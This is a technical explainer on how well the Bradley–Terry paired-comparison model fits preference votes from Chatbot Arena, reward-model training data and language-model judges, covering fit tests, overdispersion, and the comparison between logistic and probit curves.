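# How well the Bradley–Terry model and its alternatives fit human and AI preference data

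## What the Bradley–Terry model assumes about preference votes

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model for paired comparisons, which are contests or judgments between two items that produce one winner. It gives each item a single numerical score and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed it in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists later uses in wine tasting, animal behaviour, journal citations and educational assessment.

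The Bradley–Terry model has since gained two major uses in work on language models. Public leaderboards use it to rank chatbots from users' votes. Developers use it to train reward models, which score answers so that further training can steer a language model toward answers that people like. Both uses rely on assumptions that Zermelo made for chess, and votes on chatbot answers may not meet them.

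### Three kinds of preference data

The best-known votes between chatbots come from Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). Visitors who can't decide may keep chatting or choose "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models, with 77% of the conversations in English. Each vote compares two answers to one prompt, but the scores are for models, across whatever prompts users bring.

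Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each record holds a prompt, two answers to it and a label for the answer that a person preferred. Anthropic's HH dataset, for instance, has about 339,000 conversations from 143 users, and OpenAssistant has about 66,000 from 13,500. Here each answer gets its own score, given its prompt, regardless of which model wrote it.

Language-model judges are a cheaper substitute for human voters, and their verdicts are used to score both models and answers. The MT-Bench and AlpacaEval benchmarks score models by using GPT-4 to approximate human judgment on fixed questions, while UltraFeedback and Nectar are collections of machine-made preferences in which the verdicts are used to score answers. The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for who or what cast the vote.

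### The formula and the fit

Write $s_i$ for the score of item $i$. The model sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

Rearranging gives the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a win divided by the probability of a loss:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = s_i - s_j.$$

Two items with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 means 88%. These chances depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the two usual ways to fix that constant, which are setting one item's score to zero and making all the scores sum to zero.

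The standard way to estimate the scores is maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the observed votes most probable. If $i$ and $j$ met $m_{ij}$ times and $i$ won $c_{ij}$ of those meetings, the likelihood of all the votes is, apart from a constant factor that does not involve the scores,

$$L \propto \prod_{i \neq j} p_{ij}^{\,c_{ij}}.$$

Each vote contributes one factor, the probability that its winner would win.

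Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to one score gives a simple result:

$$\frac{\partial \log L}{\partial s_i} = \sum_j c_{ij} - \sum_j m_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

The left-hand sum is the number of wins $i$ had, and the right-hand sum is the number expected under the model. At the maximum the two are equal for every item, so a chatbot with 5,200 wins in 10,000 votes has fitted probabilities that add up to 5,200. Hamilton and colleagues call this the retrodictive criterion.

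Once the number of meetings per pair is known, the fit therefore depends only on each item's total wins. Hamilton and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Reversing all three results leaves every item with the same number of wins, so the fitted scores do not change. The model can also underestimate a chatbot's wins against one rival and overestimate them against another, provided the errors cancel. Its predicted totals always match the actual totals, so any test of the model has to use more detailed results.

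The scores are finite only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other, a condition Lester Ford stated in 1957. A chatbot that had won every vote would violate this condition, because raising its score would always increase the likelihood.

Leaderboards publish the scores in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. Arena multiplies its coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, a change it describes as cosmetic. The factor of 400 applies to base-10 logarithms, so on the natural scale used here, a difference of 1 in log-odds is $400/\ln 10$, or about 174 points. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%.

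The unit is named after Arpad Elo, whose chess system updates a player's rating after each game by a step proportional to the actual result minus the predicted probability. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) note in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that people usually interpret this as a running estimate of Bradley–Terry scores. Chatbot Arena first published such running ratings, then switched to fitting all the votes at once, which Chiang and colleagues considered better for statistical estimation. Running ratings can track a changing population, but they never converge to fixed values.

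### What leaderboards and reward models do with it

Chatbot Arena's designers concentrated votes on pairs of models with similar strength, where more votes are needed to tell the models apart. To correct the scores for this, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by one over the probability of drawing that pair, so that the fit approximates one in which every pair is drawn equally often. They then compute a confidence interval for each score and rank each model at one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own. LMArena has published the code for this as Arena-Rank, along with an extension that adjusts for contextual features such as style. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard.

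A reward model applies the same formula to answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual design: a language model processes the prompt together with an answer, and a small added layer converts its final internal state into one number, $r$. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_c \mid x) - r(y_r \mid x)\big),$$

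where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. This is the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model for one vote. If the chosen answer leads by 1.10, the model gave it a 75% chance and the loss is 0.29. If it trails by 1.10, the loss is 1.39.

A leaderboard fits a separate score for each model, while a reward model fits a single function for all answers, which can therefore score answers nobody has voted on. The reward model's fitted wins no longer match the observed wins exactly, as a leaderboard's do, because the network cannot adjust each answer's score separately. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so raising the scores of all answers to one prompt by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The votes therefore directly determine only the score differences between answers to the same prompt.

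### Why a ranking needs a noise model

Votes can conflict, even on the same two items. Inferring the most likely ranking from conflicting votes requires a noise model, which is a rule for how probable a "wrong" vote is. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) distinguishes two views of elections. In the first, voters want different things and the aim is a fair compromise. In the second, some candidates really are better, and each vote is a noisy perception of the true order. Maximum likelihood belongs to the second view, where each noise model produces its own voting rule.

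The oldest example is Condorcet's 18th-century model, in which a voter orders any two candidates correctly with a fixed probability above one half. Two centuries later, Peyton Young showed that the most likely ranking under this model is the one John Kemeny had proposed, which agrees with as many pairwise judgments as possible. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the Borda rule, which gives candidates points for their position on each ballot, is also a maximum likelihood estimate, under a different noise model.

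The difference can change the winner. Suppose three voters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. The Borda rule gives 2, 1 and 0 points for the three positions, so B wins with 7 points, ahead of A with 6 and C with 2. Under Condorcet's noise, A wins because the best ranking is A, B, C, which agrees with 11 of the 15 pairwise judgments, against 10 for B, A, C. Bradley–Terry fitted to the same 15 judgments puts B first, because every pair meets equally often and B has the most wins.

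There are two main arguments for the Bradley–Terry model's assumption about noise. The first is that each time a voter compares two items, the voter perceives each item's quality with some random error and picks whichever seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that arises from taking the largest of many random influences, this gives exactly the formula above. Normally distributed errors instead give the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which has a slightly different curve. The second argument is that, among all sets of probabilities that reproduce every item's total wins, the Bradley–Terry probabilities have the greatest entropy, which roughly means that they add the least beyond the data. These are decent reasons to use the model as a default, but neither is evidence about how voters behave.

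### The product rule and transitivity

Because log-odds are differences of scores, the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C must equal the log-odds of A over C. Equivalently, the odds multiply, which is why this is called the product rule.

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, so the odds are 3 to 1 in each pair. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies these odds, so A must beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even if no one has compared A and C directly. In Elo points, A is about 191 above B and about 382 above C. A model based on the normal curve would instead predict that A beats C about 91% of the time.

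The product rule holds for three items exactly when the two possible cycles of results are equally likely. With one vote on each pair, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10, or 5.6%. The chance of the opposite cycle, in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, is 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.25, also 5.6%. A model in which the product rule holds for every three items is a Bradley–Terry model.

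Two weaker conditions require only that the votes be consistent with a ranking of the items. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity adds that A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Tang and colleagues use an equivalent form of the strong condition, in which a higher-ranked item does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent.

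Bradley–Terry implies both the weak and strong conditions. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A's score is at least B's, and B's is at least C's. The gap between A and C is the sum of these two gaps, neither of which is negative, so it is at least as large as either. A larger gap never gives a lower win probability, so the strong condition holds, and it implies the weak one. This argument requires only that the curve rises, so it also applies to the normal curve.

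The reverse implications fail, as different rates for A against C show when both steps stay at 75%:

| A beats C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | fails | fails | fails |
| 60% | holds | fails | fails |
| 80% | holds | holds | fails |
| 90% | holds | holds | holds |
| 95% | holds | holds | fails |

If A beats C 40% of the time, the preferences form a cycle, because A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If A beats C 60% of the time, the order is clear, but no model that gives each item a single score can reproduce all three rates, whatever rising curve connects scores to probabilities. If A beats C 80% or 95% of the time, a curve with a different shape from Bradley–Terry's might reproduce them.

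### The assumptions that can fail

Fang and colleagues count what the model gives up. A set of $n$ items has $n(n-1)/2$ separate win probabilities, and Bradley–Terry describes them with $n-1$ free numbers. For 100 chatbots that is 99 numbers in place of 4,950. The saving rests on these assumptions:

- Win probability follows the logistic curve as the score gap grows, with no extra room for lopsided pairs or for near-even ones.
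- Every comparison has a winner. Arena voters can press "tie", so an analyst has to drop those votes, count each as half a win, or add a term for ties.
- One score describes an item against all opponents. A chatbot that is strong at code and weak at poetry gets one number, and so does an answer that is thorough but long.
- There are no preference cycles. This follows from having one score and a rising curve, but it can fail separately from the logistic shape, and its failure does more damage, because no single order then fits.
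- The order or position of the two answers has no effect. The formula gives A the same chance on the left of the screen as on the right. Sports statisticians meet the same problem with home advantage and add a term for it.
- All votes follow the same probabilities, whoever casts them and whenever, and one vote does not influence another.

The last assumption can fail even when every individual voter follows the model exactly. For example, half the voters might prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, so by the product rule they prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. The other half might split evenly on every pair. In the pooled votes, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. Applying the product rule to the two 70% rates would give 84% for A over C.

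## Testing the whole model against arena votes

A Bradley–Terry fit matches every chatbot's total wins by construction, so any evidence against the model must come from individual pairs. The natural comparison is a model that gives each pair its own win rate, which for 129 chatbots means 8,256 rates instead of 128 free scores. That model fits the observed rates perfectly, so the difference between the two fits measures how much the single scores miss.

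### Measuring misfit pair by pair

Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B 75% of the time, B beats chatbot C 75% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time, not the 90% the product rule requires. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, maximum likelihood gives 70.2% for A over B and for B over C, and 84.8% for A over C. A's fitted total still matches its observed total, because 70.2 + 84.8 equals 75 + 80.

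The deviance summarises the gap in one number. With $c_{ij}$ wins for $i$ over $j$ in $m_{ij}$ meetings and a fitted probability $p_{ij}$, it is

$$G^2 = 2\sum_{i\neq j} c_{ij}\,\log\frac{c_{ij}}{m_{ij}\,p_{ij}},$$

which is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the free-rate model and Bradley–Terry. If Bradley–Terry is true and every pair has plenty of votes, the deviance follows a chi-square distribution, whose average equals its degrees of freedom. Here these are the number of pairs minus the number of free scores, or 3 − 2 = 1, and chance alone gives a value above 3.84 one time in twenty.

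A standardized residual does the same job for one pair. It is the number of wins minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation that coin-toss noise would produce:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}-m_{ij}p_{ij}}{\sqrt{m_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}}.$$

Values beyond 2 in either direction should be uncommon. The three chatbots give these results:

| | 100 votes per pair | 1,000 votes per pair |
|---|---|---|
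| Residual, A over B and B over C | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| Residual, A over C | −1.3 | −4.2 |
| Deviance (1 degree of freedom) | 3.9 | 38.8 |
| Extra log loss per vote | 6.5 millinats | 6.5 millinats |

The signs show that A beats C less often than the scores imply. Both columns have the same percentages, but the evidence against the model is borderline in the first and overwhelming in the second.

The last row does not depend on the number of votes. Log loss is the average negative log-probability that a model assigned to the actual outcomes, and a coin toss scores 0.693. The deviance equals twice the number of votes times the extra log loss per vote, so it grows with both the misfit and the sample size. Dividing it by twice the number of votes leaves only the misfit. It is better to fit both models to some of the votes and compare their log loss on the rest, because the free-rate model always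 has the lower log loss on the votes it was fitted to.

The squared residuals also measure overdispersion, or more scatter than independent coin tosses would produce. Their sum divided by the degrees of freedom is close to 1 when the model is right and the votes are independent. A higher ratio can come from wrong probabilities or from votes that influence one another, and the ratio alone can't distinguish between these causes.

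The product rule gives another way to test the model. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that scores can reproduce a set of win rates exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of compared items. In the example, the loop from A to B to C and back gives 1.10 + 1.10 − 1.39, or 0.81. A nonzero sum does not imply a preference cycle, since A is still the best of the three here. Noise also produces nonzero sums, so an analyst has to check whether they are larger than chance would produce. On votes from Chatbot Arena, Xing finds a larger discrepancy than sampling noise can explain and concludes that no single score per model can represent those votes.

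The chi-square distribution is an approximation, and it becomes less accurate when there are many items and few comparisons between any two. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, studies this case and notes that the usual large-sample theory for logistic regression does not cover it, because the number of scores grows too fast relative to the number of comparisons. The approximation is better for leaderboards than for most sports, because leaderboards have few competitors and many votes.

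### A likelihood-ratio test on 1.49 million battles

Tang and colleagues tested the model on eight collections of contests, including 1,493,621 Chatbot Arena battles among 129 models. Most pairs of players in large game collections never meet, which makes a free win rate for every pair a poor alternative there. They instead added two numbers to the Bradley–Terry formula and checked whether these improved the fit. Their procedure has five steps:

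1. Toss a fair coin for each battle and, on heads, swap the two models and reverse the result.
2. Split the battles at random into two equal halves.
3. Fit a model to one half, and use it to compute two extra numbers, $g_1$ and $g_2$, for every battle in the other half.
4. On that other half, fit plain Bradley–Terry, and then fit it again with log-odds $s_i - s_j + \alpha_1 g_1 + \alpha_2 g_2$, re-estimating all the scores along with the two weights.
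5. Double the gain in log-likelihood. This is the test statistic.

If Bradley–Terry is true, the chance of winning depends only on the scores. The extra numbers come from other battles, so their true weights are zero and any gain from adding them is noise. The statistic then follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. Tang and colleagues multiply that distribution by 1.25 to be safe, since the unscaled version can understate how large the statistic gets by chance when a model has many scores to fit.

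They first used the two models' scores from the training half as the extra numbers. With these, the test did not reject Bradley–Terry on the Arena data.

That result is weak evidence in the model's favour, because a test using these numbers had little chance of detecting a misfit. Any weighted combination of two training scores is a multiple of their difference plus a multiple of their sum. Yan shows that the weight on a difference between fixed attributes of two items can't be estimated separately from the scores, because the scores absorb it. The sum is the same whichever model comes first, so after the random swaps it can't favour either one. By this reasoning, a test with this feature should not reject the model on any dataset, yet Tang and colleagues report a statistic of 2,020 with it for online chess. One possible cause is that the roughly 185,000 chess scores were not fully optimised.

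For Arena they then built a feature aimed at structure that single scores can't express. Each model gets two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and the training half supplies the values that best predict its battles from the log-odds

$$u_i v_j - u_j v_i.$$

The expression $u_i v_j - u_j v_i$ is just a difference of scores if every model has the same $v$. Otherwise it can also describe matchups that a difference of scores can't, including a full cycle. For example, if three models have $(u, v)$ equal to (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each beats the next about 70% of the time, and the third beats the first equally often. The two extra numbers for a battle are the products $u_i v_j$ and $u_j v_i$.

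With this feature the Arena statistic was 73.1, which rejects Bradley–Terry. The reported p-value is $1 \times 10^{-3}$, but under the stated reference distribution 73.1 has a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-13}$, and a p-value of $10^{-3}$ would correspond to a statistic of about 17. The appendix describing the test gives no other distribution for Arena, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint. The model fails at the usual thresholds either way, though $10^{-3}$ would be much weaker evidence from a second attempt on the same data.

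The random swaps in step 1 cancel any advantage from being listed first, so Tang and colleagues tested only whether the win probability averaged over both orders follows Bradley–Terry. Their test would not detect an effect of position on votes.

Arena also does not pair models at random. Models of similar strength meet more often (the correlation between the two models' strengths is 0.37 across battles), and who meets whom can depend on earlier results, so information about the test half might leak into the training half. A follow-up test therefore used each model's running Elo rating just before the battle as the extra numbers, since that rating depends only on past results. The Arena statistic was 872.28 with an update step of 0.01, which moves a rating by at most 1.7 Elo points per battle, and 819.05 with a step of 0.08. Both have p-values below $10^{-10}$.

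These larger numbers don't necessarily mean a larger flaw in the noise model. A running rating follows a model's recent results, so it improves prediction whenever a model's standing drifts over time, even if every vote obeys Bradley–Terry with that week's scores. The follow-up test therefore rejects the combination of Bradley–Terry and fixed scores. The test with $u$ and $v$ mixes early and late battles in both halves and bears more directly on matchups. Drift could still contribute there, because pooling votes from different conditions can break the product rule.

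### How well the rejected model predicts

Tang and colleagues then compared how well five rating systems predicted battles, choosing the best settings for each system. Each system predicted the result of every battle, then used that result to update its ratings. The figures below are average log losses over all the Arena battles.

| System | What it estimates | Log loss on Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | One score per model | 0.6607 |
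| Glicko | One score per model, with its uncertainty | 0.6602 |
| TrueSkill | The same, with a normal curve in place of the logistic | 0.6611 |
| Elo2k | Eight numbers per model, able to express matchups and cycles | 0.6611 |
| Free pairwise rates | A separate win rate for each pair | 0.6619 |

The losses of all five systems are within 1.7 millinats of one another. Elo's loss is 32 millinats lower than a coin toss's, and the two systems that don't give each model a single score do no better than Elo. A loss of 0.66 mostly reflects unpredictable votes. A forecaster who knew the exact odds would have the same loss if every battle were a 63–37 contest.

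Tang and colleagues explain why a model that fails statistical tests of fit can predict as well as models that capture patterns it misses. They split a system's average loss into misfit error and regret. Misfit error is the loss that remains even with the best fixed parameters, chosen in hindsight. Regret is the extra loss from having to learn those parameters as the battles come in. A richer system has less misfit error but more regret, so its total loss may be no lower.

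They prove a limit on Elo's regret. The rating update is a step of online gradient descent, which adjusts parameters slightly after each observation in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Because the Bradley–Terry loss is convex (it has no false minima), the average regret after $T$ games among $N$ players is at most a constant times $\sqrt{N/T}$. The guarantee doesn't require Bradley–Terry to be true or the players' strengths to stay fixed. Elo2k has no such guarantee, and the free pairwise rates require estimating thousands of quantities.

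Which part matters more then depends on the number of games per player. In simulations with 1,000 players and 100,000 games, where the win rates violated the Bradley–Terry model, Elo predicted better than the richer systems. With 100 players and the same number of games, the richer systems could predict better than Elo. The paper's estimate of where this change happens is very roughly 1,000 total games per player, or about 2,000 played by each, since every game involves two players. Professional tennis is far below that, with 190,230 matches among 7,245 players, and Elo scored 0.6242 there, against 0.6365 for Elo2k and 0.6820 for free pairwise rates (lower is better).

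This explanation fits Arena less well. Each model took part in about 23,200 battles on average, which makes Arena one of Tang and colleagues' densest datasets, so regret should have become small. They note that Arena is an exception because the best Elo2k fit in hindsight is nearly identical to the best Elo fit, which left Elo2k little to gain. Arena votes do contain structure that single scores miss, but little of the kind that Elo2k captures.

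Results differ for a dense dataset with strong matchups. Tang and colleagues had 62,453 games among 27 deck types in the card game Hearthstone, where some types are built to beat others. Elo scored 0.6898, free pairwise rates 0.6853 and Elo2k 0.6847, so both alternatives improved on Elo by about 5 millinats. Hearthstone's test statistic was still lower than Arena's, at 49.0 compared with 73.1, because Arena had 24 times as many contests, which outweighed its much smaller misfit.

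### Why a million votes reject almost any simple model

The test used half of the Arena battles, about 747,000, so its statistic of 73.1 amounts to a gain of 0.05 millinats per vote. The same calculation for Hearthstone gives 0.8 millinats, sixteen times as much. If the follow-up test covered all the Arena battles, its statistic of 872 amounts to 0.3 millinats per vote.

Near even odds, a predicted win rate that is off by $\delta$ adds about $2\delta^2$ nats of log loss per vote. A gain of 0.05 millinats per vote could therefore come from correcting an error of half a percentage point, or about 3 Elo points, in every prediction. It could also come from correcting errors of 5 percentage points in 1% of the votes, if the predicted win rates for the other 99% were already exact. A single statistic for the whole data set can't distinguish these cases, and the second would matter a good deal to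 anyone interested in the affected pairs.

The same arithmetic gives the smallest misfit that such a test can detect. With 747,000 votes, errors of about 0.14 percentage points (about one Elo point) are enough for a typical result to cross the 5% threshold, provided that the extra numbers track those errors. With 10,000 votes, the errors would have to be about 1.2 percentage points. No one expects a formula with one number per chatbot to describe a changing crowd of voters with different prompts to within 0.14 percentage points. A rejection with 747,000 votes was therefore close to certain in advance, so it is weak evidence about whether the scores are good enough to use.

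A small change in log loss does not prove that a model's errors are unimportant. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) explains that log loss is very flat near even odds. Suppose two chatbots are 0.5 apart in log-odds and the model understates that gap by 10%. The predicted win rate is then wrong by about one percentage point, which might matter to a developer comparing two versions, but the error raises log loss by only about 0.3 millinats per vote. The paper also tests richer models that had to learn special pairs from the votes alone. These improved log loss by at most 0.2 millinats per vote overall and did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs they had not seen, which agrees with the forecasting results of Tang and colleagues.

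### Overdispersion in two Arena releases

The overdispersion ratio measures scatter across all pairs, whatever its pattern, so it can pick up misfit that a feature built to detect a specific pattern misses. Bakshi and colleagues computed it for two public releases of Arena votes. The first has 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. After dropping ties, they kept the 2,650 pairs with at least 50 votes, and the ratio was 1.71. The second has 135,634 votes on 53 newer models from April to July 2025. It has 981 pairs with at least 30 votes that were not ties, and the ratio was 1.13.

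With that many pairs, chance would move the ratio by only about 0.03 on the 2024 log and 0.05 on the 2025 release, so both ratios are above 1 by more than noise. A fixed error in a pair's win rate raises the ratio more as votes accumulate, just as the residuals grew in the example with three chatbots, so the lower 2025 ratio doesn't mean that the newer votes fit much better. Dividing the ratio minus 1 by twice the number of votes per pair gives an approximate misfit per vote. This is 0.8 millinats for the 2024 pairs, which had about 430 votes each, and 0.5 to 0.7 for the 2025 pairs, which had at most 138 each and probably nearer 90 without ties. By this rough estimate, the misfit per vote hardly changed between the releases.

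An extra loss of 0.8 millinats corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points per pair, or 14 Elo points. That is much more than the half a percentage point from the test with $u$ and $v$, which could detect only errors that followed one specific pattern. The 2-point figure may be too high, because it assumes that all the overdispersion comes from wrong win rates. Differences between voters don't create overdispersion by themselves, since a vote by a randomly drawn person is still one coin toss with the pooled probability. But several votes by the same person on the same pair can create it, as can many votes on copies of one prompt.

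The overdispersion ratio also explains why free pairwise rates forecast no better than Elo. A win rate estimated from $m$ votes is noisy, which adds about $1/(2m)$ nats per vote to the log loss on new votes. With 430 votes per pair, this is 1.2 millinats, more than the 0.8 that the free rates could recover. Free rates predict better only when the ratio is above 2, which is also the threshold under Akaike's information criterion, a common rule for choosing between models. The ratio for the 2024 log is 1.71, so one score per chatbot predicts better on average, although free rates could still be worthwhile for the pairs with the most votes.

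Overdispersion also makes the results of other tests look more certain than they are, because those tests assume coin-toss noise. The usual correction is to divide the test statistic by the ratio. Bakshi and colleagues did this for their test of whether votes between closely related models are more one-sided than the scores imply. On the 2024 log, the statistic fell from 177.6 to 104 and the p-value remained below $10^{-21}$. On the 2025 release, the statistic fell from 13.3 to 11.8 and the p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.008. Dividing Tang and colleagues' statistic of 73.1 by 1.71 gives about 43, which would still reject Bradley–Terry.

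### The same checks on language-model judges

With language-model judges, researchers can collect as many verdicts as they are willing to pay for and compare every pair of models on the same prompts. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, used this to run several goodness-of-fit checks side by side. They tested 20 language models on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, which has ten questions in each of eight categories such as coding and writing. GPT-5.2 wrote four paraphrases of each question, bringing the total to 400 prompts. Two judges, GPT-5 and the open model M-Prometheus-14B, then compared all 190 pairs of models on every prompt, so each judge gave 50 verdicts per pair in each category.

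Huang and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry separately for each judge and category, counting a tie as half a win for each side, and issued a warning whenever one of these checks crossed a fixed threshold:

- The deviance has a p-value below 0.05 and is also at least 1.5 times its degrees of freedom.
- The largest standardized residual is at least 3, or more than 10% of pairs have residuals beyond 2.
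- At least 20% of the variation in the pairwise results is cyclic, meaning that no set of scores can represent it.
- On held-out questions, the log loss of Bradley–Terry exceeds that of free pairwise rates by at least 0.02.

The deviance threshold accounts for the sample-size problem by requiring a minimum size of misfit as well as a small p-value. A category with two or more warnings counts as "likely misspecified", and one with a single warning counts as "possible".

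With all verdicts included, GPT-5 had two likely cases, two possible cases and four categories without a warning. Prometheus had no likely cases, three possible cases and five categories without a warning. On held-out questions, Bradley–Terry predicted slightly better than the free rates for both judges, by 0.001 for GPT-5 and 0.003 for Prometheus.

That last comparison is weaker evidence of a good fit than it looks. The free rates came from about 40 verdicts per pair, so by the reasoning above, their noise would add about 12 millinats per verdict to their loss. Bradley–Terry could therefore lead by 1 millinat and still misfit by several, well above the Arena estimate. The threshold of 0.02, or 20 millinats, is also high, at nearly two-thirds of Elo's advantage over a coin toss on Arena. Counting ties as half wins makes the deviance and residual checks more lenient too, because half wins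 vary less than the coin tosses that the formulas assume.

Huang and colleagues designed the checks to evaluate a filter. For each prompt they counted how many cycles of three or four models appeared among the verdicts, and then kept only the prompts with few cycles. They tried keeping the best 25 of the 50 prompts in a category, and also keeping the best two versions of each question:

| Judge | Prompts kept per category | Likely | Possible | No warning | Bradley–Terry's held-out lead |
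|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | All 50 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.001 |
| GPT-5 | Best 25 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5 | Best 2 per question | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.007 |
| Prometheus | All 50 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0.003 |
| Prometheus | Best 25 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.004 |
| Prometheus | Best 2 per question | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.005 |

The paper presents the table as evidence that the filter reduces misfit. The warnings do fall for GPT-5, but the number of possible cases for Prometheus rises from three to four under one version of the filter. Part of the improvement is built in, because Bradley–Terry can't represent cycles and the filter removes the prompts that produced them. The filter also discards half or more of the verdicts, which weakens every check that depends on sample size and makes the free rates noisier alternatives to the model.

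Huang and colleagues caution that their checks measure whether a judge's verdicts are consistent enough for one score per model, so a judge that steadily prefers long answers, or whichever answer comes first, could pass them all. To reduce the effect of answer order, they ran each Prometheus comparison in both orders and fell back on separate scores when the two verdicts disagreed, but they ran GPT-5 on each pair only once.

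## Logistic noise, normal noise and ties

The tests on Arena votes reject Bradley–Terry without showing which of its assumptions is wrong. The model assumes that a logistic curve turns a score difference into a win probability and that every comparison has a winner. Both assumptions are easy to replace while keeping one score per chatbot, and statisticians have had alternatives to both since the 1960s or earlier.

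### From noisy impressions to a curve

A voter's noisy impression of item $i$ is $u_i = s_i + \varepsilon_i$. Item $i$ beats item $j$ when $\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i$ is less than $s_i - s_j$. The win probability is therefore $F(s_i - s_j)$, where $F(d)$ is the probability that $\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i$ is less than $d$. The distribution of the errors determines $F$.

If the errors are normal, their difference is also normal, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the resulting formula, known as Thurstone's model:

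$$p_{ij} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the impressions of item $i$. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, also called probit, gives every item the same standard deviation. The denominator is then a constant that the scores can absorb, which leaves $p_{ij} = \Phi(s_i - s_j)$.

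If the errors instead follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the probability that an error is below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Write $d$ for $s_i - s_j$. Item $i$ wins if $\varepsilon_j$ is below $\varepsilon_i + d$, so averaging over all values of $\varepsilon_i$ gives

$$p_{ij} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})\,\exp(-e^{-(x+d)})\,dx = \int_0^\infty e^{-t(1+e^{-d})}\,dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

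The middle step substitutes $t = e^{-x}$, and the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. The noise doesn't have to follow a Gumbel distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows for reward models that it is enough for the difference between two answers' noisy scores to follow a logistic distribution with scale 1.

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, describe the errors as differences in taste rather than mistakes. Each person adds a personal amount to a value that everyone shares, and the distribution of those amounts across the population determines the curve. If each person votes only once, we can't tell from the votes whether people misjudge a shared standard or have different standards. Zhang and Ying also list curves from other distributions, including the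 Cauchy, and remark that the logistic and normal curves are often the most accurate when the options are close in value.

### How many votes separate the curves

Votes on only two items can't distinguish the logistic curve from the normal one, however many votes there are. If A beats B 75% of the time, Bradley–Terry matches that rate with a score gap of 1.10, and probit matches it with a gap of 0.674. The curves make different predictions only when the votes cover more pairs than there are free scores, which takes at least three items.

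In the earlier chain of two 75% steps, Bradley–Terry predicts 90.0% for A over C. Probit doubles its own gap to 1.349 and predicts $\Phi(1.349)$, or 91.1%. The two predictions differ by 1.13 percentage points. To detect a difference $\delta$ from a predicted rate $p$, a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85\times 0.09}{0.0113^2} \approx 5{,}500$$

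votes between A and C. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. This calculation treats the two 75% rates as known exactly. If the analyst has to estimate them as well, the test needs roughly 10,000 votes on each of the three pairs.

The required number changes enormously with how lopsided the pairs are:

| Win rate at each step | Bradley–Terry, A over C | Probit, A over C | Votes needed on A against C |
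|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59.90% | 59.92% | 44 million |
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 740,000 |
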